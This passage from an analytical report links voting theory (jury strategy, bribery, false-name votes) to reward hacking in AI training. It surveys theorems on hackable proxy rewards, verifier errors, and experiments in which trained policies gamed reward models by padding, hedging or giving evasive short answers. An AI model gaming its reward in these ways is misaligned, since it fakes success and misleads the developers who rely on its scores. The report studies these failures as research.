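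Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that under unanimity, jurors with innocent signals vote guilty some of the time in equilibrium. If they all voted guilty every time, guilty votes would carry no information and jurors would have no reason to follow them. For the three jurors here, the rate is about 31%. The table shows the same calculation for a jury of eleven.

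| Jurors | Votes needed to convict | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All | By their signals | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 3 | All | Strategically | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| 3 | Majority | By their signals | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 11 | All | By their signals | 0.0002% | 98.0% |
| 11 | All | Strategically | 20.5% | 47.8% |
| 11 | Majority | By their signals | 7.8% | 7.8% |

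With eleven jurors, unanimity convicts more innocent people than majority rule does, and also acquits more guilty ones. With three jurors, it convicts fewer innocent people, so the case against unanimity depends on the size of the jury. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, allowed signals of many strengths and found that as juries grow, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes, except unanimity.

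Unanimity, however, does badly because it leads to too many acquittals, not because jurors vote strategically. The jurors share a goal, and by departing from their signals they partly make up for this. Doing so lowers the overall error rate from 34.2% to 32.0% in the three-person jury and from 49.0% to 34.2% with eleven jurors. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, proved a related general result. When voters share a goal and voting by their signals gives the good results that Condorcet promised, some equilibrium also gives those results.

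Simple majority avoids the problem in this example because it is symmetric. With three jurors, a vote is pivotal when the other two disagree. One guilty signal and one innocent signal cancel out, so the juror can rely only on their own signal, which is still 70% accurate. But Duggan and Martinelli point out that jurors can safely vote with their signals only under majority rule or something close to it, and only if neither mistake is too much worse than the other.

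When evidence is less symmetrical, majority rule can also give jurors a reason to vote against their own signals. Suppose guilty defendants produce a guilty signal 90% of the time, and innocent ones produce it 40% of the time. A juror who sees a guilty signal and decides alone would put the chance of guilt at 69%. But if the other two jurors split, the three signals are two guilty and one innocent, and the chance of guilt is only 46% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 against 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096), so that juror should vote innocent. The one innocent signal outweighs the two guilty ones because guilty defendants so rarely produce it.

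Real jurors talk before they vote, and this may be the most serious objection to applying the model to trials. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) defends unanimity by adding discussion and mistrials to the model. If jurors share a goal and have only two possible signals, one non-binding show of hands is enough to reveal everything they know, and they can then all vote for the same verdict. A split jury also often leads to a new trial rather than an acquittal. A juror's vote can then change the outcome when the other two jurors both vote innocent as well as when they both vote guilty, so being pivotal no longer points only towards guilt.

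Discussion may not always be so frank. Duggan and Martinelli note that a show of hands cannot convey the finer shades of opinion that jurors form during a trial, and Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than some people had thought. Duggan and Martinelli also describe early laboratory experiments by McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, whose results roughly matched the strategic model. These results suggest that the effect is more than a mathematical curiosity, but how much of it occurs in real juries is still unclear.

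### Who votes and who counts

Strategy-proofness also assumes that voters care only about which option wins. A bribe breaks this assumption by rewarding voters for how they vote, and it can be cheap. Suppose a developer wants a three-member committee to approve a project that would cost each member €10,000. The developer promises each member €11,000 for a decisive yes vote and €1 for a yes vote that is not decisive.

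If the other two members agree with each other, the third cannot change the result and gains €1 by voting yes. If they disagree, the third member loses €10,000 by voting yes but collects €11,000. Yes is therefore the best vote whatever the others do. When all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so the developer pays €3 in total for a decision that costs the committee €30,000.

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider can control a committee at no cost if they can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. The members have to believe the outsider's promise, and the outsider has to be able to find out how they voted, so a secret ballot makes the scheme much harder to carry out.

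A voter who cannot buy votes may still be able to cast extra ones under false names. In an online poll where anyone can open several accounts, a supporter of A never gains by voting for B but can gain a lot by voting for A a hundred times. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from casting additional votes. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, found that almost no useful rule meets this standard while also treating the options alike and never penalising anyone for taking part. With two options, the most responsive rule that qualifies is to choose an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise to toss a coin.

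When options A and B have one vote each, treating them equally gives each a 50% chance of winning. If A had a better chance at two votes to one, A's supporter in the tied election would cast a second vote. To prevent this, two to one must also be a coin toss. The same argument applies to three to one, and so on. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that even 100 votes against 1 would end in a coin toss.

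They improved on this by supposing that each extra vote has some downside for the voter, such as the effort of opening another account. If that downside equals 15% of what winning is worth to the voter, the best rule gives the leading option a 65% chance with a lead of one vote, 80% with two, 95% with three and certainty with four. A unanimous vote still wins outright. An extra vote never adds more than 15 percentage points, so casting one never leaves the voter better off. In a very large electorate, the result is rarely close enough to need the lottery, and the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

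The protection weakens quickly as accounts get cheaper. If an extra vote costs a thousandth of what winning is worth, a lead of fewer than 500 votes is not enough to win with certainty. The protection also fails against groups. In a two-against-two election with the 15% cost, both supporters of A could agree to cast one extra vote each. That raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 30% of what winning is worth at a cost of 15%. Wagman and Conitzer found a rule that resists such groups, but it often picks the less popular option. With a cost of 10% and support for A anywhere between a third and two-thirds, it does so at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. Checking voters' identities may work better, but someone outside the voting rule has to do it.

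The count also needs a trustworthy outsider. If five people vote for A and four for B, a clerk who records one of A's ballots as a vote for B changes the winner, even though every voter was honest. Now suppose that nobody tampers with the count, but a machine has a 10% chance of misreading each ballot. A's supporters still have no reason to vote for B, because a vote for A is counted correctly nine times out of ten, but the machine would declare the wrong winner of that five-to-four election about 29% of the time. If it misread more than half of all ballots, A's supporters would do better to vote for B. Strategy-proofness means that voters can't gain by voting dishonestly once the options, the voters and the method of counting are set. It doesn't prevent the people who choose those things from manipulating the result.

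## Whether the two-outcome result carries over to rewards

In a majority vote between two options, a voter can misreport their preference only by voting for the option they like less, which never helps them. Training involves no ballots, so the matching question about rewards is whether a policy can raise its measured reward while true success falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is possible. Its theorems leave very little room for a safe reward that differs from what the designer wants. There is an exception for two outcomes, but most pass/fail rewards do not qualify.

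### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions, usually the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the designer uses in training instead. The pair is hackable if changing from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected reward *J*₁ under one function and lowers the expected reward *J*₂ under the other, so that *J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′). If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

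A pair of reward functions is automatically unhackable if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or if one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected reward. The remaining question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always carries out one fixed plan, the proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward. A plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true reward can't fall. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and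 lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

Overlooking details can also be harmless or harmful, depending on the true values. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding them equally never reverses the order of two plans. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, equal rewards do reverse the order of two plans. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 under the proxy and cleaning the kitchen earns 1, but the kitchen is really worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth only 2.5.

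A simplification is a proxy that gives equal rewards to some policies whose true values differ, but never reverses a ranking and never ranks one policy above another of equal true value. For example, giving equal rewards for rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 2 is a simplification. If every room is worth 1, a proxy that leaves out the kitchen is not a simplification, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen even though they have the same value.

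### Why random policies make hacking possible

The proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable with respect to the true reward if the robot can only follow fixed plans, but hackable if it can also act at random. A robot that cleans the attic and kitchen 90% of the time, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.8. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

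Chance matters because expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. For a longer task, visit counts replace the probabilities. These are the average number of times a policy takes each action in each situation, usually with later steps counting for less. In both cases, a policy that follows one plan half the time and another plan the other half has an expected reward exactly equal to the average of theirs.

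A proxy can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still rank gambles between them incorrectly. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and a proxy scores them 1, 0.4 and 0. The order is right, but getting the middle outcome for certain is truly better than an even gamble between the other two (0.6 against 0.5), while the proxy scores it as worse (0.4 against 0.5). To rank gambles correctly, the proxy must also get the relative gaps between outcomes right. The same problem arises when voters rank three options, because a ranking alone doesn't show how they compare a certainty with a gamble.

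Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this difficulty is general. If two non-trivial reward functions form an unhackable pair over the set of all policies, including random ones, they must be equivalent. The abstract loosely states that one of the two must be constant, but the theorem also allows two functions that rank every policy identically.

A short proof works when a system can pick one of two policies at random and then stick to it. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Consider mixtures that play the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's score rises continuously from the lowest to the highest possible under each reward. Any other policy therefore ties with the mixture at some λ = α under the first reward and some λ = β under the second.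 If α is smaller than β, the mixture with λ halfway between them scores higher than the policy under the first reward and lower under the second, which would make the pair hackable. The same happens if α is larger. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and both rewards rank all policies by that number.

For policies that choose each action afresh, Skalse and colleagues need a longer geometric proof. It covers any set of policies with some "volume", meaning that the set contains a policy together with every small variation on it. The theorem therefore still applies if we consider only policies that already do well under the proxy, or only those that hardly ever act at random, because both sets have volume.

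One of their illustrations uses a two-valued reward. The true reward is a bell curve over positions on a line, and the proxy is a step function, with one value on one side of a cut-off and a higher value on the other. With illustrative numbers, positions A, B and C have true rewards of 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1. Starting from B, one policy moves to A or C with equal probability, and another stays at B. Compared with moving, staying raises the average proxy reward from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the average true reward from 0.65 to 0.4. The proxy never ranks two fixed positions in the wrong order, but it fails here because it gives B, which is barely past the cut-off, the same reward as C.

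### Finite sets of policies and a correction

Exceptions reappear when only finitely many policies are possible, as with the robot's eight fixed plans. For any reward function on a finite set of policies, there is a second, non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it (Theorem 2 in the same paper).

The proof gradually changes the first reward function into its exact opposite. Every ranking of one policy above another must reverse during this change, passing through a tie first. When the first tie occurs, no ranking has reversed yet, but the changed function is no longer equivalent to the original. The change must also follow a path on which the reward function never becomes trivial, because otherwise the first tie might be between all the policies at once.

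Such a path does not always exist. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, there is a single comparison to make, so a second reward function can only rank them as the first does, reverse that ranking or score them equally, which makes it trivial. Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved that these are the only three possibilities whenever the visit counts lie on a line, however many policies there are. They regard the theorem's omission of this condition as minor because most sets of policies easily meet it, but it fails in two-outcome tasks.

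### With two outcomes, only the direction must be right

Suppose a task can end in only two ways, A and B. Expected reward then has the same form as a voter's expected utility, so it either always rises or always falls as A becomes more probable, unless A and B earn the same reward. Any two functions that reward A and B differently therefore rank policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. The argument is this report's own, made for comparison with voting, and its conclusion is a simple case of the result that Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved for policies on a line.

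This is the true counterpart of the voting result. If A is the better outcome, any proxy that gives A the higher reward is unhackable, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 100 and −3. This holds even if the policy is random or training stops halfway. The only possible mistake is to give the worse outcome the higher reward, in which case every gain in proxy reward is a loss in true reward.

The result still holds with some noise in the marking. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of true successes and 20% of failures, and these chances do not depend on anything else about the attempt. A policy with a true success rate of *s* then has a pass rate of 0.2 + 0.7*s*, which rises whenever *s* does. Similarly, the machine that misreads one ballot in ten gives no one a reason to vote falsely. Gupta and Joshi call such errors random and distinguish them from systematic errors, which a policy can learn to trigger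 because they depend on some property of the response.

Two-outcome tasks are rarer than they look. An email filter that labels one message as spam or not spam has two possible outcomes, but with two messages there are already four. Suppose a correct label on either message is worth 1 to the designer, but the proxy gives 1 for the first message and only 0.2 for the second. A filter that labels the first message correctly half the time and the second every time averages a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.7. If it instead labels the first correctly 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time, its true reward falls to 1.3 while its proxy reward rises to 0.9. The proxy is therefore hackable on the pair, even though it rewards the correct label on each message.

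### Two values can hide more than two outcomes

A pass/fail reward has two values, but responses that receive the same value may differ in ways the designer cares about. Take the problem 17 × 24 again, and suppose the designer wants only the right number. Let *x* be the answer "408", *y* the answer "four hundred and eight", and *z* a wrong number. Both *x* and *y* are true successes, but the verifier passes only *x*, so *y* gets the same reward as *z*.

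| Policy | Pass rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers *y* | 0 | 1 |
| Answers *x* or *z* with equal chances | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the pass rate from 0 to 0.5 but halves true success. This counterexample, also derived here, uses only three outcomes and one kind of verifier error. The proxy and the goal form a hackable pair even though each has only two values.

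False positives have the same effect. Suppose we replace *y* with *w*, a false positive. A policy that chooses *x* or *z* with equal probability has a pass rate and a true success rate of 0.5, while one that always chooses *w* has a pass rate of 1 and a true success rate of 0.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes pass/fail checking as a form of compression, in which different behaviours receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may both earn a pass. This does no harm when the behaviours are equally good. A pass/fail reward puts every response into one of two groups, but a graded reward can also give different behaviours the same score, so the problem doesn't come from having only two values.

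The two-outcome result applies only if these groups match the designer's own, so that the pass rate equals the true success rate. If neither reward is trivial, Theorem 1 implies that any systematic error makes the pair of rewards hackable when random policies are included.

### Which way the verifier errs

The definition of hackability does not distinguish false positives from false negatives, although their consequences are very different. Suppose first that each policy always gives the same response. A proxy and a goal are then hackable if switching from one response to another can raise the mark while lowering the true value. When both are pass/fail, the old response must be a correct one that the verifier fails (a false negative), and the new response must be an incorrect one that it passes (a false positive). For these policies, a pass/fail proxy and a pass/fail goal are therefore hackable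 exactly when the verifier makes both kinds of error.

The table gives the results for each combination, all derived here assuming that the marks and the true values both vary across responses.

| Systematic errors the verifier makes | Policies that each give one fixed response | Random policies | What the pass rate reveals about true success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unhackable | Unhackable | Its exact rate |
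| False negatives only | Unhackable | Hackable | It is at least this high |
| False positives only | Unhackable | Hackable | It is at most this high |
| Both | Hackable | Hackable | Neither limit |

#### False positives only

Public test suites for programming tasks come close to this case. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats such tests as a one-sided check, because failing one is evidence that a program is wrong, but passing them all doesn't prove that it is correct. The paper also considers asking a language model to search solutions for errors. Nothing in this method prevents false negatives, where the model rejects a valid solution, so developers have to measure how often they occur.

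With fixed responses and false positives only, the pair counts as unhackable, but this offers little protection. A program that works and a program that merely satisfies the tests both earn a proxy reward of 1, so moving from the first to the second loses all the true reward while leaving the proxy unchanged. This is not hacking under the definition, which requires one reward to rise while the other falls. Optimising the pass rate does not favour real success over false success, so any preference for real success has to come from somewhere else, such as the habits a model had before training.

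More feedback from the same verifier cannot show which accepted responses are correct and which are hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this with two hypothetical worlds. Each response gets the same mark in both worlds, but the accepted responses that are correct in one are hacks in the other. A monitor that sees only the marks must make the same judgement in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Even if it guesses at random, its chance of being wrong about a given accepted response is at least one half in one of the worlds.

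Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues for this reason that "proxy up, true reward down" does not cover every case of reward hacking. In one case Wahi describes, revising the prompt of a system in commercial use raised its explanations' pass rate with a judge model from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

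#### False negatives only

A verifier that never passes a failure gives a much stronger guarantee. Every pass is then a true success, so a policy truly succeeds at least as often as it passes. For example, a policy that passes 90% of the time truly succeeds at least 90% of the time. This lower bound, derived here, holds for both random and fixed policies, regardless of how the policy was produced or how strongly it was optimized.

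The pair is still hackable, as the three answers to 17 × 24 showed, but the bound limits how far true success can fall. Suppose one policy answers *x* 90% of the time and *y* otherwise, while another answers *x* 95% of the time and *z* otherwise. Moving from the first to the second raises the pass rate from 90% to 95% but lowers true success from 100% to 95%. Moving between policies that pass at least 90% of the time can lower true success by at most ten percentage points. A policy that always passes also always truly succeeds, whereas with false positives it could pass every time without ever truly succeeding.

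Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". They suggest that later work could ignore reversals in which the true reward changes by less than some small amount, which would separate these two cases. They also point out that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking. A policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is enough to make a pair hackable, but training may never come near that policy, just as a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

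Few verifiers are guaranteed never to pass a failed attempt. If false positives make up at most 2% of a policy's attempts, a pass rate of 90% still means a true success rate of at least 88%. But the 2% limit describes the current policy's attempts, and the share of false positives can grow as training changes the policy. An audit of the verifier before training therefore does not establish that the limit will hold afterwards.

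### A guarantee that depends on the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy is too restrictive to be useful, since hardly any realistic proxy ranks all policies perfectly. Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from a base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

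In a traffic simulator, for example, Laidlaw and colleagues used average speed as a proxy for short journeys. The two were correlated under ordinary driving. But when they trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left the drivers behind them stuck.

They prove a lower bound that allows errors in both directions:

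true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations under that policy. The correlation between the two rewards is *r*. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It grows especially fast when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did.

Suppose 45% of a base model's attempts are true successes that pass the test, 45% are true failures that don't pass, 5% are false positives, and 5% are false negatives. The correlation between passing and true success is 0.8. If training raises the pass rate from 50% to 90% by making every passing response more common by the same factor, the proxy gain is 0.8 standard deviations and χ² is 0.64. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4 standard deviations, or 20 percentage points. The actual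 gain is 32 points, from 50% to 82%.

If training instead produced only the false positives, χ² would be 19 and true success would fall to zero. The bound would then permit a loss of more than 100 percentage points, so it would guarantee nothing. It is therefore useful only while a policy stays fairly close to behaviour on which someone has compared the proxy with the truth. The bound applies to both graded and pass/fail rewards, so it too gives pass/fail rewards no special protection.

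### Pass marks on graded goals

Many goals are matters of degree, such as how fast a program runs or how much money a decision earns. A designer may turn such a goal into a pass/fail reward by choosing a pass mark. Suppose the possible payoffs are 10, 6 and 5, and anything worth at least 6 passes.

| Policy | Pass rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 for certain | 1 | 6 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise 5 | 0.9 | 9.5 |

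Training on the pass rate favours the certain 6, even though its average payoff is 3.5 lower than the gamble's. This example is the report's own, and in it the verifier makes no mistakes about which payoffs reach the pass mark. When payoffs are certain, the pass mark only simplifies them, by treating 10 and 6 as equal. It misleads when there are gambles because it gives no credit for exceeding the mark and ignores how narrowly the 5 misses it.

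A high pass mark can cause the opposite problem. If only a payoff of 10 passes, an option that yields 10 with a 20% chance and otherwise nothing passes more often than one that always yields 6, even though the first option averages only 2. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies this effect in a method that trains a policy to imitate its own successful attempts. Its example has 100 options with payoffs between 0 and 1. One reliably yields about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5, with payoffs clustered near 0 and 1.

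In a calculation from these distributions, the reliable option passes about 92% of the time with a pass mark of 0.8, and a typical volatile option passes 30% of the time. With a pass mark of 0.99, the rates fall to 1.5% and 6.4%, so the volatile options look better even though they are worse. Consistent with this, Russo found that moderately high pass marks improved average payoffs faster than training on the payoffs themselves did, while very high ones made the policy worse than before.

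A pass/fail reward can represent a graded goal without distorting it. Russo describes a faithful pass/fail reward, which scales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and passes each attempt with a probability equal to its scaled payoff. In the example with payoffs of 10, 6 and 5, dividing by 10 gives the certain 6 a pass rate of 0.6 and the gamble a pass rate of 0.95 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5). The pass rate equals the average scaled payoff for every policy, random or not, so the proxy and the goal are equivalent.

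This reward is noisy, since the same attempt may pass one time and fail the next. It also requires a verifier that can measure the payoff accurately, and anyone with such a verifier could use the payoff itself as a graded reward. The pass/fail reward is mainly of theoretical interest, as an example of a two-valued reward that is as safe as the graded reward it came from.

### Where the comparison with voting is loose

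Strategy-proofness removes a voter's reason to misreport a preference, but a trained policy doesn't report preferences. The verifier assigns the pass or fail marks, so a false positive is more like a clerk miscounting a ballot than a voter falsifying one. Strategy-proofness doesn't prevent that kind of error.

The two results also compare different things. Strategy-proofness compares one voter's honest and dishonest ballots using the same preference, while hackability compares two reward functions over many policies. Both results use the mathematics of lotteries over two outcomes.

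The analogy becomes exact when people supply the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labellers compare responses, and they may have their own wishes about how the finished system should behave. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that labellers can steer the result of existing methods for combining diverse preferences by misreporting their own. With one such method, a single labeller can make the final policy almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

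Labellers can still manipulate the result when each of these comparisons has only two possible answers, because the answers together select one policy from many. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem directly to show that any strategy-proof training method must, in the worst case, behave like a dictatorship of one labeller or like a "duple", which always chooses between the same two actions. The duple is the familiar exception for two outcomes, but both actions may be nearly worthless to everyone. With *k* labellers, a strategy-proof method can guarantee no more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average benefit, so with ten labellers it may lose nine-tenths of that benefit.

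The method avoids the impossibility in much the same way as voting does when the candidates can be placed on a line. It estimates each labeller's preferences separately, takes the median on every feature, and chooses a policy using cautious estimates. Under assumptions about which policies are available and how well the comparisons cover them, the method is approximately strategy-proof, and the remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons.

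## Pass/fail rewards compared with graded rewards in experiments

A hackable pair makes hacking possible, but training finds a hack only if differences in reward between attempts push it toward one. A pass/fail reward has far fewer of these differences than a graded one. This is a practical argument for coarse rewards, and it could hold even in the many tasks that the two-outcome result doesn't cover.

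### What a cut-off removes

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the absolute size of the gaps between rewards makes no difference. If a reward model gives four equally good answers 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 and 7.04, their scores relative to the group run from −1.34 to +1.34, just as they would if the rewards were 1, 2, 3 and 4. Training therefore pushes the policy towards whatever earned the extra hundredths, perhaps a longer answer or a warmer tone. Under a pass/fail reward, all four answers pass and every relative score is zero, so training doesn't favour any of them.

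A cut-off still passes wrong answers that score above it. In this invented example, a reward model has marked four attempts at one question. The last three columns give the relative scores under three ways of using the marks.

| Attempt | Mark | Graded reward | Pass mark of 0.5 | Pass mark of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 0.80 | +0.57 | +0.58 | +1 |
| Correct and padded | 0.86 | +0.80 | +0.58 | +1 |
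| Wrong but confident | 0.74 | +0.34 | +0.58 | −1 |
| Wrong and plain | 0.20 | −1.71 | −1.73 | −1 |

A pass mark of 0.5 gives the padded answer and the plain one the same reward, so padding no longer helps. But it also reinforces the confident wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones, whereas the graded reward reinforced it less. A pass mark of 0.8 solves this problem, but only someone who already knows which answers are wrong can tell that 0.8 is the right mark. Pass/fail rewards remove small score differences that training could exploit, but they still reward any wrong answer that scores high enough to pass.

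### Rounding a reward model's scores

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. They measure discriminative ability, the chance that the better of two responses scores higher by more than some tolerance, and specificity, the chance that two equally good responses score within that tolerance of each other. Oversensitivity is 100% minus specificity.

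One of their prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers, but the reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. The gap was so wide that Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8.

Their theorem describes a simple case in which rounding removes oversensitivity completely. Responses are either good or bad, and good ones score one unit more on average. Each score also contains an error spread evenly between −½ and +½, so no bad response beats a good one. With a tolerance of ε units, discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). The average of the two peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. Rounding at a cut-off halfway between the good and bad averages raises both measures to 100%.

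This result depends heavily on the assumption about errors, which keeps every bad response below the halfway point. The rounded reward therefore has no false positives, the errors that rounding cannot fix. Viswanathan and colleagues also prove a version with bell-shaped errors, where some bad responses do reach the halfway point, and rounding still improves the average of the two measures.

In practice, nobody knows where the halfway point lies. The method runs the reward model four times on each response, switching off a random 2% or so of the network each time. The variation between runs indicates how uncertain a score is. The method then groups responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount, and gives the groups whole-number rewards in order. These rewards are coarser than the original scores, but they can have more than two values.

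Viswanathan and colleagues tested this on prompts with several right answers. Each cell below gives discriminative ability first and specificity second, in per cent.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Two values, split at the median | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 and 42.4 | 67.6 and 60.4 | 97.4 and 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 and 45.2 | 67.3 and 60.1 | 96.0 and 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 and 41.4 | 66.5 and 59.4 | 82.6 and 78.5 |
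| ArmoRM | 93.3 and 35.4 | 65.7 and 58.7 | 85.4 and 56.0 |

The plain two-value reward had a lower average than the raw scores for all four reward models. A median split fails about half of the responses however many of them are good, so this result is stronger evidence against that cut-off than against pass/fail rewards in general.

In a controlled experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. In its training data, 80% of preference pairs favoured following instructions and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A policy trained on clustered rewards hedged less and kept following instructions.

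They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on raw and clustered rewards from the four existing reward models. They used two strengths of KL penalty (the term that discourages departures from the reference model) and three benchmarks, for a total of 24 comparisons. Clustered rewards did better than raw ones by more than a standard deviation in 10 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14.

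Clustering never did worse by that standard, but the standard is lenient. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 51.6% with raw rewards and 33.4% with clusters. This does not count as a loss because one clustered run did very badly, which raised the standard deviation to 28 points. Some of the gains came from reducing the harm done by training. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, accuracy on MATH fell from 47.2% before training to 20.8% with raw rewards, but only to 45.1% with clusters.

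In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison while training a companion chatbot. Their reward model estimated the probability that a reply was better than a reference answer. They trained once with this probability as a graded reward and once with a yes-or-no reward. The policy hacked the reward model by writing longer and longer replies. The yes-or-no reward delayed the onset of this hacking, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it prevented it. A separate change, scoring replies against a reference answer instead of on their own, moved the onset from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, which gives a rough idea of how long a delay can be in this setting.

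In the same project, hacking occurred with a reward that was pass/fail from the start. One judge model classified replies as human-sounding or not, without access to the rest of the conversation. It was right in about 91% of test cases, yet training against it produced natural-sounding replies that didn't fit the logic of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues had to switch to a judge that also received the earlier messages.

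They saw a similar result when training a judge of empathy. A reward for the verdict alone soon hit its ceiling while performance on held-out cases got worse, and the judge's reasoning became fragile. Multiplying that reward by a score for the quality of the reasoning kept performance improving. The graded reward probably did better because it measured the quality of the reasoning, which the verdict left out and rounding could not have supplied.

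### Pass/fail marks for factual accuracy

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a pass/fail reward to make models state fewer falsehoods. A second model compares the whole response with documents retrieved from the web. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

The experiments compared the pass/fail reward with two graded rewards. One, VeriScore, is the share of a response's claims that the documents support. The other is a rating of general quality from 0 to 10. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model rates the answers above those of a rival.

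| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Pass/fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |

VeriScore reduced falsehoods in long answers almost as much as the pass/fail reward, but the answers became worse in other ways. Chen and colleagues found that the model had learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to speak in generalities. A response with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9, and adding ten trivial truths raises the score to 0.95 even though the false claim remains. Both versions fail under the pass/fail reward because they contain that false claim.

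These rewards also differ in what they check. VeriScore checks whether each claim is supported, while the pass/fail check reads the whole response and looks for contradictions. Two further experiments help to separate the effects. When Chen and colleagues kept the same verifier but asked it for a factual rating from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's bias towards certain styles of response. This is good evidence that a coarser reward helps. But when they turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward by cutting it at 0.5, it remained sensitive to style and the quality of the answers still fell. A cut at 0.5 is also lenient, since a response can pass when half its claims lack support.

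The successful pass/fail reward could also be gamed. Under a weak KL penalty, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which made few claims that could be contradictory. A stronger penalty stopped this. In the main experiment, the reward reduced the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

### Partial credit for wrong answers

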